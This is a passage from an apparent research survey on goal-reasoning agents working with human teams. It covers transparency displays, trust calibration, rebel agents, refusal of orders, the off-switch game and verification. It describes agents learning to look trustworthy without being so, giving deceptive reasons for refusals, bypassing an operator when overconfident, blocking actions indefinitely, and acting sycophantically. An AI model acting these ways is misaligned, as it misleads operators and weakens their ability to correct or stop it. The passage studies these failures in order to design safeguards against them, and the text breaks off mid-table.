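The evidence can be ambiguous, as in Gillespie and colleagues' demonstration, a scripted mission in which a sniper attacks the squad. When a soldier called "man down", the agent had already inferred that an unknown person had fired towards one of its teammates. It found two explanations for the call: somebody had just been shot, or somebody had been injured earlier and the soldier was only now mentioning it. The agent kept both explanations but passed only the more plausible one to the plan recogniser.

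By then, two soldiers had abandoned their route to deal with the sniper, but the plan recogniser didn't detect the change at once. It identified their new goals correctly after further observations, including one soldier taking up a defensive position by a tree. Until then, an agent that copied its teammates' last recognised goals would have kept investigating the route despite the sniper.

The demonstration doesn't show what this agent would have done, because its goal selector wasn't finished and its goal never changed. Gillespie and colleagues planned to start with an expert's criteria for changing goals, partly because switching to an incorrect goal could harm the mission. They also wanted the agent to consider how teammates' goals had changed over time. For example, if a soldier who normally scouts took on a goal reserved for squad leaders, the agent could infer that something had happened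 to the leader and tell central command.

It might be safer to pass both explanations on and look for a goal that suits either. If the soldiers could be retreating or helping a casualty, staying close to them is reasonable in both cases. This won't always work, because some pairs of explanations require opposite responses.

Gillespie and colleagues proposed evaluating the agent by its mission success and by the precision and recall of its inferences. Precision is the share of the agent's conclusions that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that it recognises. If the squad changed its goal 20 times and the agent reported 25 changes, 15 of them correctly, its precision would be 60% and its recall 75%. They also planned to remove or replace individual components to measure how much each one contributed. The evaluation would also need to record delays, since the agent in the sniper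 scenario reached the right answer late. Precision and recall also count every mistake equally, although missing an ambush is much worse than missing the end of a rest break.

Agents can avoid some of this guesswork by telling each other what they intend. Swoboda and colleagues let robots attach promises to their goals, stating which facts will become true once a goal is achieved. In their example, two robots mine and process a material. Without promises, a robot can't form the goal of emptying a machine until the machine has finished. If its partner has promised that the machine will finish soon, the robot can form the goal and start planning earlier. But if the partner breaks down, the robot is left with a plan based on something that never happened. Soldiers in an ambush are unlikely to publish formal promises, but the vehicle could still announce its own intentions to them.

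### Letting teammates see the agent's reasons

Jessie Chen and colleagues introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014 to set out what an agent should announce. Each of its three levels of information supports one part of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the squad member's display uses the model. The last column below applies the model to an invented report from the underwater vehicle.

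| Level | Information | Squad member | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | Its location, resources and goal, and what it thinks the squad is doing | Survey suspended; heading for the safe point |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The main motive for its action, such as saving time or resources | Active pings heard; hostile vessel assumed |
| 3 | Predictions and their uncertainty | Expected resource use and time to its destination | Enough charge for 80% of the survey if the pings stop within an hour; the vessel may be harmless |

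The squad member's display includes what the agent believes about its human teammates, which is especially useful when the agent has to infer their goals. A soldier running towards a casualty could look at the display, see that the vehicle has inferred that the squad is retreating, and correct it. If the display showed only the vehicle's own goal, the soldier would know that it was leaving but not which belief to correct.

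People also need a way to correct the agent. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent explaining that its plan depends on three constraints. An operator with better information might know that one of them doesn't matter and tell the agent to ignore it. The underwater vehicle's operator could likewise tell it to ignore the pings from a fishing boat. Chen and colleagues therefore extended the model so that people and agents share their goals, reasons and predictions with each other. They planned to add controls that would let soldiers change the priority of the squad member's constraints. People make mistakes too, so these controls shouldn't be able to override an invariant such as the battery reserve.

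A display is useful only if it matches the agent's actual state. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found a problem of this kind in a language for programming BDI agents, which have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In that language, an agent discards a task when it can make no further progress, whether the task has succeeded or failed, so a teammate who sees the task disappear can't tell which happened. Their version labels each task as pending, active, successful or failed.

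It also estimates progress by dividing the agent's position in its plan by the length of the plan. An agent at step three of four reports 75%. If that step fails and the agent switches to a five-step plan, it reports 40% at the second step. The percentage is easy to compute, but a teammate can't treat it as a share of the total time, since one step might take a few seconds and the next several hours. GRIM's single measure, the length of search pattern still to cover, is easier to interpret for a survey.

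Archibald and colleagues also let designers list situations that need a person's attention. In their example, a drone with a faulty engine lands and sends its coordinates to a human teammate. They used model checking on a model with 44 states to confirm that the statuses and alerts behaved as specified. For the alert, they checked that the agent would *eventually* adopt the task of sending it, so a real system would also need a deadline. People may still overlook an alert that arrives on time. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a display called *Goal Terrain*, which would show alerts alongside the team's goals, its progress and the likely outcomes, but the paper reports no test results for it.

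### Whether explanations calibrate trust or only raise it

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can reliably do. People who trust an agent too little may not use it or may spend all their time checking it, while people who trust it too much accept its mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 80 are correct. An operator who accepts all of them makes 80 good decisions. Another operator accepts 70 of the correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 85 good decisions. Measured by recommendations accepted, the second operator trusts the agent less, but uses it better. To find out whether an explanation calibrates trust, researchers therefore have to compare how people respond when the agent is right and when it is wrong.

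The best-known study of the squad member didn't report this comparison. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) asked 60 participants to watch for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the robot. Each participant used four displays, in varying order. The simplest showed only level 1 information, and the others successively added the robot's reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

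Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it showed only the current state and reasons. They also anticipated the robot's future state better than with either simpler display. The differences were modest. Chen and colleagues report effect sizes ($\eta^2$) of 0.061 and 0.066 for understanding, so the choice of display accounted for about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement.

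Trust followed a similar pattern. Participants trusted the robot most when the display included predictions but not uncertainty, with an effect size of 0.097. Trust was slightly lower when the display also showed uncertainty, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Selkowitz and colleagues found no difference in workload between the displays, and Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) found none either in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. The extra information therefore doesn't seem to have added to participants' workload, at least in a laboratory. The higher trust ratings are harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserved it.

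Better evidence of calibration comes from experiments in which an agent recommended plans for several unmanned vehicles and a person decided which to use. Some of the recommendations in Mercado and colleagues' (2016) experiment were wrong. Participants were best at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones when they saw all three levels of information. They also trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and tested uncertainty separately. Participants again performed best with the most information, which now included uncertainty, but they took longer to respond. That delay could be a serious problem for a squad under fire, though it matters little when planning a survey.

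Chen and colleagues also review two experiments with less encouraging results. Participants guided a convoy with the help of RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes. Some participants received only the recommendation. Others also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group received the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

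When participants knew little about the alternative route, those who received only the reason chose routes better and showed less complacency (uncritical acceptance of the agent's advice). Participants who also received the age of the information performed about as badly as those who received no reason, and both groups reported *more* trust in the agent than the group that performed best. Chen and colleagues suggest that people found the age hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago might still be there or might have cleared.

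When participants had information about both routes, the effect of RoboLeader's reasons depended on how prone to complacency participants said they were. Those who described themselves as less prone performed better than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons. Overall, the reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent participants more than they helped anyone.

Together, these experiments suggest that an explanation helps when a person can use it to check the agent's recommendation. For example, a person can compare "dense fog ahead" with a weather report or a camera image. Information that is hard to interpret can make an agent seem more thorough without making its mistakes easier to find. The results also show why designers shouldn't choose between displays using trust ratings alone, which would have led them to reject the display that worked best in the RoboLeader experiment.

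A second limitation is that most of these experiments examined people's trust in an agent's routes and plans for a goal that somebody had already set. A goal-reasoning agent also decides when to abandon a goal, and an operator could reasonably trust the underwater vehicle to survey accurately without trusting it to recognise a hostile vessel. One overall rating would hide that difference, so it would be more useful to measure trust separately for each kind of goal change.

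The reasons a language-model agent gives for an action, like its to-do lists, may not match what produced the action. A teammate who finds those reasons convincing could trust the agent more and perform worse, as some RoboLeader participants did. It would probably help if the agent pointed to evidence the teammate could inspect, such as the file it had read or the test that had failed.

### Inverse trust

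Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) argue in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* that trust between people and agents has to be mutual. Most computational measures of trust help an agent decide how far to trust someone else, based on past dealings or third-party reports. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha instead describe a robot that estimates how trustworthy it seems to a human teammate and adapts its behavior accordingly.

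The robot can't observe most of what affects a person's trust, such as their experience with other robots. It can observe its own performance, which earlier research found to be among the strongest influences. The method works in a loop:

1. The robot carries out tasks and records how well it performs.
2. It estimates from this record whether the operator's trust is rising, falling or staying the same.
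3. If its behaviour seems trustworthy, it carries on. If its behaviour seems untrustworthy, it tries a different one.
4. It stores what it tried and what worked as a case, and draws on similar cases the next time it has to adapt.

In a simple version, the robot could add a point each time it completed a command and subtract one each time it failed or the operator interrupted it. It might keep its behaviour, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles, once the score reached 5 and change it if the score fell to −5. Engineers would then not have to work out every operator's preferences in advance.

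The group tested the method in a simulated robotics environment, comparing a robot that learned from earlier adaptations with one that didn't. Both could find trustworthy behaviour. *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning*, by Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, explains that the stored cases improve later adaptation. In further simulations, the robot benefited from explicit feedback as well as from what it could infer. It also explained why it had changed its behaviour, and its explanations closely matched the operator's assessment. The results are promising for a preliminary method, but they come from limited simulations.

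By 2018, the group had tested inverse trust only on agents with fixed goals. Feedback is harder to interpret when an agent can change its goal. A robot with a fixed goal can reasonably conclude from an interruption that it is pursuing the goal in the wrong way, but an operator who interrupts the underwater vehicle during a retreat might object to its route or to the retreat itself. If the vehicle guesses wrong, it could learn to retreat faster when the operator didn't want it to retreat at all.

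Performance may also be a poor guide to how much people trust a robot. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied operators who remotely controlled a swarm of robots during a search. The operators tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance. An inverse trust estimate based on performance would therefore have been wrong about these operators. Designers could make the estimate more accurate by including the swarm's appearance, but the robots might then learn to move in ways operators liked, whether or not this helped the search.

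### When looking trustworthy is easier than being trustworthy

As the swarm example suggests, any agent that adapts to gain trust may learn to look trustworthy without being so, even if it has no intention to deceive. Suppose the underwater vehicle finds 95% of mines at low speed and 70% at high speed, but finishes in half the time at high speed. In an area with 20 mines, it would find 19 at low speed and 14 at high speed. An operator who sees only that the survey finished early won't know about the five extra missed mines until a ship hits one. The operator will be pleased, so the vehicle's trust estimate will rise and it will keep the higher speed.

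In a chapter that Abbass and colleagues summarise, Kate Devitt divides trustworthiness into competence and integrity. An agent's completed commands are at best evidence of competence. They reveal little about whether it would report its own mistakes, and an agent that hides a failure may score higher than one that admits it.

The problem would become more serious if trust influenced the choice of goals. The Naval Research Laboratory group considered giving M-ARTUE, its agent with general motivators, an additional motivator for building trust. Suppose the underwater vehicle scores a retreat at 0.80 and the survey at 0.70, and therefore retreats. Now suppose it also has a trust motivator with an urgency of 0.5, and operators are happier to see a survey (fitness 0.9) than a retreat (fitness 0.2). The survey's score rises to $0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.15$, while the retreat's rises only to $0.80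 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.90$. The vehicle would stay near a vessel it believed to be hostile because its operators would prefer to see it continue the survey.

Designers can prevent that mistake by keeping the agent's estimate of trust out of goal selection and the invariants. The agent could still use the estimate to adapt its speed, its distance from obstacles or how often it reports, within limits the operator had approved. This gives up some of the flexibility that made inverse trust attractive, but a mistaken estimate could do much less damage.

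Engineers can also measure performance independently by placing dummy mines in the survey area and basing the score on how many the vehicle finds. High speed would then no longer seem like an improvement. The dummies would have to resemble real mines closely, or the vehicle might learn to find only dummies.

A more ambitious reply is to reward the agent for calibrated trust, giving it a point when the operator accepts a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one, and taking a point away otherwise. This removes the reward for persuading people to accept bad advice. But an agent that was always obviously wrong would also get a perfect score, because the operator would reject everything it suggested. The reward would therefore also have to depend on how well the team performed its task. Someone would also have to know which recommendations were correct, which is easy in a simulator but often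 impossible at sea.

Even a well-designed trust score could discourage useful disagreement. An operator may lose trust in an agent that refuses an order, although a well-founded objection can also increase trust. If the agent learned mainly from operators who disliked objections, it would learn to stay quiet when it had information they lacked.

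## Deciding when the agent should object or refuse

Suppose the underwater vehicle surfaces to report, and its operator orders it back down to survey one last line. The vehicle's sonar has detected a fishing net across that line, but the operator doesn't know about it. If the vehicle just obeys, it may be lost in the net. The operator would much rather have heard an objection.

An agent may also have grounds to refuse an order that is unethical or would endanger somebody the operator can't see. Some orders are impossible, such as surveying ten kilometres on a battery that will last six. It is better to refuse that order at the surface than to fail partway through, out of contact.

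### Rebel agents

In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) use the term "rebel agent" for an agent that can object to or reject a goal or course of action it has been given, or challenge how others behave. Rebellion can range from reluctance to outright refusal. A rebel agent normally cooperates with the person it objects to and shares at least some of that person's goals. Aha and Coman think most rebellions start from a difference in information. One side may know a fact that the other doesn't, or the difference may be more subjective, such as the agent's view of how much work its teammates can take on.

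They classify rebellion in three ways. Rebellion is explicit if the agent openly protests, and implicit if it only expresses an opinion that differs from everyone else's. It is inward-oriented if it concerns the agent's own behaviour, and outward-oriented if it concerns somebody else's. It is reactive if it answers a request, and proactive if the agent raises the matter unprompted. Refusing to survey the last line would be explicit, inward-oriented and reactive. Warning the operator, without being asked, that the recovery boat is drifting towards the net would be outward-oriented and proactive.

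Aha and Coman also describe four stages. In pre-rebellion, the agent observes changes that bear on its motives. In deliberation, it weighs whether to start or stop rebelling. In the third stage, it expresses the rebellion. In post-rebellion, it responds to people's reactions by repeating its objection or giving way. Post-rebellion matters most for safety, because an agent that never gives way has taken the decision from its operator.

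Motivating factors drive a rebellion, while supporting factors, such as whether an objection is likely to work, help determine whether and how it happens. Aha and Coman's motivating factors include ethics, safety and solidarity with a team, but also self-actualization, so an agent might object to a task because it would learn little from it. An operator who needs a minefield surveyed has no reason to accept that objection, so designers should list the permitted grounds for refusal, just as they list permitted goals. They should also be wary of a trigger that Aha and Coman mention, in which the agent rebels when a quantity such as "discontent" rises above 5. If discontent built up over several orders, the agent could refuse a harmless order because of earlier ones.

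### Conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions for a robot to check before it accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: the robot has learned or been programmed to carry out the task.
2. Capacity: its body is capable of the task.
3. Goal priority and timing: nothing more pressing prevents it from starting now.
4. Social role and obligation: its relationship to the person giving the order obliges it to obey.
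5. Normative permissibility: the task breaks no ethical or safety rule.

Their robot handles obligation and permissibility with a logical rule:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha, \varphi) \wedge \neg \text{per}(\alpha, \neg \varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha, \varphi)$$

An agent adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can assign certain reserved ones. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone if pursuing it could harm any agent, including itself.

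In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated this promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when ordered again.

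The demonstration shows that a robot can connect a refusal to a specific fact and withdraw it when the facts change. Briggs and Scheutz presented it as a proof of concept and had not yet evaluated the method with human participants. The robot also accepted the promise without checking it. If an operator tells an underwater vehicle that the net is gone, the vehicle should check with its sonar before entering the area.

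Their definition of "unsafe" would also need narrowing, because it covers any goal that could cause harm, however unlikely. Any dive could damage the underwater vehicle, so with a complete set of rules it would never leave the surface. Designers would have to set a level of risk that justifies refusal, and probably a higher one when only the vehicle is in danger.

### Intelligent disobedience

If a blind person tells a guide dog to step into the road as a car approaches, the dog refuses to move. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants artificial teammates to have the same ability. She uses a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone:

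1. The agent has global objectives, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out the handler's local objective, such as reaching a shop.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get there.
4. It checks whether that plan is consistent with both kinds of objective.
5. If there is a conflict, it mediates by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or overriding the command.

Briggs and Scheutz's robot judges the order it has just received, while Mirsky's model also covers the plan behind the order. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. Suggesting a different route at once leaves the handler more options than refusing at the kerb. But the robot could be wrong about the plan, since the handler may intend to stop before the crossing.

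Mirsky expects disobedience to take stronger forms as agents become more autonomous. A guide dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle has briefly taken control. A highly autonomous warehouse robot might break through its fence to remove explosives during a fire. Weaker forms can still be a nuisance. In one of her examples, a grammar checker corrects an error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction, though the user might have chosen the original wording deliberately.

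She recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, clearly defining where the agent may act on its own, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers. She also warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey. Someone trying to stop a mine survey, for instance, might send the underwater vehicle false signs of danger.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the guide-dog case as a game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower who can recognise harmful actions either obeys or blocks it, which leaves the world unchanged. The leader gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for coming to harm. The follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if a safe route to the goal exists, two optimal players will reach it, even though the follower gets no reward for reaching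 it.

If no safe route exists, the players are in a *safety trap*. The leader can propose only actions that are harmful or lead nowhere, and the follower can keep blocking the harmful ones forever. Because the follower scores a point for each block, it prefers this to reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky assume an unchanging environment, so the delay doesn't harm the leader. But an underwater vehicle that blocked every route home because each crossed a shipping lane would eventually run out of power and drift, perhaps into the lane.

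### How refusal affects trust

In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that how a robot phrases a refusal matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate robots' responses to risky orders. In one written scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either complies, refuses while expressing worry, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Participants rated refusals that offered an alternative as the most trustworthy and refusals that expressed worry as the most empathic.

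Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to build a simulated human partner and trained robots to work with it. Explaining refusals helped sustain the partner's trust. When the researchers removed the option to comply with high-risk orders, the robots stopped complying unsafely. Another method, which penalised safety violations during training, made the robots more cautious but worse at their tasks.

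The simulation adds little evidence about trust, because its simulated partner reacts according to formulas fitted to the original ratings. Those ratings came from people who read about an overloaded crate, and people may react differently when a robot overrules them at work. Higher ratings also don't show that trust is calibrated, which researchers could test only by including mistaken refusals. The simulated robot's threshold for refusing also depends on its partner's trust and mood, which seems unwise because neither affects the crate's weight.

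Even a polite objection can make an agent seem less helpful. Mirsky's *Bad AI, Good AI* describes an experiment in which people found a robot that interrupted them significantly less helpful, even when the interruptions caused no objective decline in the team's performance. If an agent objects to every small risk, its operator may therefore ignore the objection that matters.

An agent may also become dangerously good at justifying itself. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses an agent's ability to produce alternative narratives that support its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". If designers rewarded the underwater vehicle whenever its operator accepted a refusal, it could learn to report nets that weren't there. A refusal should come with evidence the operator can inspect, such as the sonar image.

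### The off-switch game

An agent that can reject bad orders can also reject good ones, including orders meant to correct its mistakes. This is the main argument against rebel agents. The ability to reject orders conflicts directly with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people alter it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would choose to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

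"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is designed to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, and the robot treats that decision as evidence about whether the action is good.

Suppose the underwater vehicle is considering a detour to inspect a wreck. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the operator would value the detour at +10, and a probability of 0.4 that the operator would value it at −20 because it could reveal the vehicle's position. Switching off is worth 0. If the operator knows which case is true and always decides correctly, the expected values are:

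$$\text{act} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

$$\text{defer} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Deferring is best because the operator will allow the detour only if it is good. An operator who makes the wrong decision one time in five will block some good detours and allow some bad ones:

$$\text{defer} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-20) = 3.2$$

The vehicle still does better by deferring. But if it becomes 95% sure that the detour is good, the result changes:

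| Vehicle's confidence | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect operator | Defer to one who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With the operator who sometimes errs, the vehicle has an incentive to defer only when its confidence is between about 33% and 89%. It would switch itself off below that range and bypass the operator above it. At 95% confidence, for example, it gains more by going ahead than by deferring.

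In general, the incentive to defer is

$$E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

where $U$ is the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't use a fixed error rate. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, the operator would block the good detour about 12% of the time but allow the bad one only about 2% of the time. At 95% confidence, deferring would then be worth about 8.35, still slightly less than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the original assumptions as typically unrealistic, so it extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

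Sometimes an agent should bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the 95% in the table is the vehicle's own estimate. If the vehicle is overconfident and the true probability is 60%, acting has an expected value of −2, compared with 3.2 for deferring. The vehicle would then bypass its operator just when it needed correction. Making the agent doubt everything isn't a solution either, because it would achieve little.

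In the game, the person also has information that real operators may lack. An operator who doesn't know about the net will make mistakes however rational they are. The vehicle can reduce those mistakes by explaining what it has found. At 95% confidence, deferring is better than acting if the operator errs less than about 9.5% of the time. If a sonar image reduced the operator's error rate from 20% to 5%, deferring would be worth about 9.0, compared with 8.5 for acting. Informing the operator can therefore restore the incentive to defer, so an agent has good reason to object before it considers refusing.

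### When the agent misjudges its operator

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn what a person wants from her orders. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates how much she cares about each feature of an action, then takes the action that scores best by that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

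If the robot's model of the person is correct, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person isn't perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a learning robot obeyed less and less often, until it followed the person's orders only when they were optimal.

However, the robot's model may leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the underwater vehicle's model includes time and information but not staying unnoticed, and the operator orders a long route around a passing vessel. The vehicle calculates that the detour would waste time and gain no information, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the direct route. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made robots obey more,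 and they still did better than the blindly obedient one. Designers should therefore include too many possible concerns rather than too few, although they can't include one that nobody has thought of.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of initial orders (ten in their test). Treating each order as if it were the first, the robot finds the preferences that best explain it, then checks whether it would have obeyed the order given those preferences. If it would have rejected more than a small share of the orders, its model probably lacks something, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But if none of the underwater vehicle's first ten orders depended on staying unnoticed, the check would miss the problem.

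Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for refusals based on a guess about what the operator really wants. A refusal based on a sonar reading or a battery level is easier to justify, because the agent can show the operator the measurement. The measurement may be wrong, but the operator can check it without arguing about their own preferences.

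### From objection to counter-action

An agent that disagrees with an order has several possible responses, and they differ greatly in what happens if the agent is mistaken. For the order to survey the last line, they might look like this:

| Response | What the vehicle does | Likely cost if there is no net |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Reports the net, then obeys if the operator repeats the order | A short delay |
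| Ask for reasons | Asks why the line matters and whether the operator knows about the net | A longer delay |
| Decline | Stays at the surface and waits for another order | The last line of the survey |
| Act against the order | Goes home and ignores further orders | The rest of the mission and, for a time, control of the vehicle |

The effects of declining an order are easier to limit than the effects of acting against it, because declining only removes an option. If the vehicle declines by staying at the surface, designers have one fallback to check, and they can estimate before launch what the operator would lose. If it may instead choose any of ten actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences, many of which could affect other people. A vehicle that declines also remains available for the next order, so the operator can correct a mistake.

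This advantage depends on having a safe way to do nothing. A car that declines to continue and stops on a motorway may cause a crash. If the underwater vehicle declines an order to move while drifting towards a ship, both may be damaged. In Jones and colleagues' scenario of a sailor overboard, a ship that declined an order to turn back would leave the sailor in the water.

Where inaction is dangerous, designers can approve a specific counter-action in advance and limit when it starts, what it involves and when it ends. They could let the underwater vehicle turn away from an imminent collision, whatever its orders, for at most 60 seconds. It would then have to report what it had done and await instructions. Such a rule won't cover every emergency, but without it the agent would have to decide for itself when to make an exception to its orders.

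Orders to stop or to change the agent's goals need stricter treatment. The agent may object to them but shouldn't be able to decline them, because the operator could then lose the ability to correct other mistakes. If an immediate stop would be dangerous for an underwater vehicle, designers can define "stop" beforehand as moving clear of the shipping lane and surfacing. A vehicle that can't decline stop orders will also obey mistaken ones, but this usually does less harm than losing the ability to stop it. It should still check that the order comes from somebody with the authority to give it, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot does for reserved goals.

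### Published rules for language models

Leading developers of language models draw a similar line between disagreement and resistance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets a model voice disagreement, propose alternatives or decline a task as a conscientious objector. It forbids the model to express disagreement through deception, sabotage, or resistance to shutdown or retraining. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, models should point out when a request seems to conflict with a user's broader aims, but respect the user's final decision.

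These documents describe intended behaviour, which training may not produce. Models can object too little as well as resist too much. Mirsky recounts how a version of ChatGPT became so agreeable that OpenAI added tests for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) to its quality checks.

Declining is also more complicated for a language-model agent than for a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database could leave both copies incomplete. It should raise any concerns before it starts, and its designers should give it a tested way to restore the original if it has to stop later.

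## Verifying the agent's goals and decisions

Rules about which goals an agent may adopt and which orders it may refuse can protect people only if the agent's program applies them correctly. The underwater vehicle's designers would want to know before launch that no sequence of sonar readings can make it survey where it shouldn't or ignore a stop command.

A vehicle might start surveying while a diver is in the water because a mistake in its program makes it survey even when it believes a diver is there. Or the program might be correct, but the vehicle believes no diver is there because its sonar missed the diver. Or the vehicle might do exactly what its designers specified, but nobody told them that the operator wanted it to stay away from divers. Verification therefore has to check whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, whether those beliefs are true, and whether it was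 given the right goal, and no single method can check all three.

| Method | Are the choices correct? | Are the beliefs true? | Is the goal right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking the agent's program | Yes, for every input in the model | No | No |
| Monitoring assumptions during the mission | No | Detects some false beliefs | No |
| Reviewing properties and example runs with the operator | No | No | Detects some omissions |
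| Testing a language model and studying its internals | Only in the situations tested | Only in the situations tested | Gives clues |

### Checking choices instead of outcomes

Verifying everything a vehicle causes in the real world would take a model of the whole world. The simplifications in such a model tend to end up deep in its code, where users can't find them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replace a property of the world with a property of the agent's beliefs:

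$$G\,\neg bad \quad \text{becomes} \quad G\,B\,\neg bad$$

Here $G$ again means "at every step from now on", and $B$ means "the agent believes". The left side requires that nothing bad ever happens, while the right side requires only that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening.

This works for BDI agents because they store their beliefs and goals explicitly. Dennis and colleagues write their agents in the Gwendolen language, where each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of things to do. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) then runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can save its state and return to it. When the agent requests sensor readings, AJPF supplies one possible combination, follows the program, then returns to the saved state and tries the next combination until it has explored them all. As it does this, it checks the agent's beliefs,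 goals, intentions and actions against the stated property.

Ordinary model checking examines a model of a program, which may differ from the program itself, whereas AJPF runs the code that the agent will use in operation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason to choose BDI agents, and adds that the checking doesn't slow the agent down because it happens beforehand.

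### A check with three states

A very small invented program for the underwater vehicle is enough to show what such a check involves. At each step, the sonar reports either a diver or clear water, and the agent updates its belief. It then applies whichever rule matches, if any:

1. If it isn't surveying and believes there is no diver, it adopts the survey goal.
2. If it has no goal and believes there is a diver, it adopts the goal of waiting.

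The designers first check that the vehicle never *adopts* the survey goal while it believes a diver is in the area. The program passes because the only rule for adopting that goal requires the vehicle to believe no diver is there. They then check that the vehicle never *has* the survey goal while it believes a diver is there, and the program fails. The checker returns a counterexample with two readings, clear water and then a diver. The vehicle starts its survey after the first reading, and no rule makes it stop after the second.

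The designers add a third rule, which replaces the survey goal with waiting when a diver appears. The corrected program has three reachable states:

| Current state | After "clear water" | After "diver" |
|---|---|---|
| No goal yet | Survey | Wait |
| Surveying, no diver believed | Survey | Wait |
| Waiting, diver believed | Survey | Wait |

None of the six transitions leads to the agent surveying while it believes a diver is present, so the property holds for a mission of any length. Testing every sequence of 20 readings would take $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ runs and would not show whether the property still holds after a twenty-first reading.

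The result doesn't cover cases where the sonar misses a diver. It also allows a run in which the readings keep alternating and the vehicle starts and abandons its survey at every step, which the operator probably wouldn't want.

### What the method found in a satellite program

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a program that moves satellites into formation. Its programmers hadn't written it with verification in mind, and they had already tested it in simulation and on physical models. A "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures during the simulations, and people pushed the models off course during the physical tests.

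One component turns continuous measurements, such as fuel pressure, into discrete beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken". The researchers could therefore read off from its code every belief that the sensors might produce. Some of their results, from a dual-core laptop, were:

| Property, under stated assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches its position if no thruster fails | 33 | 10 seconds |
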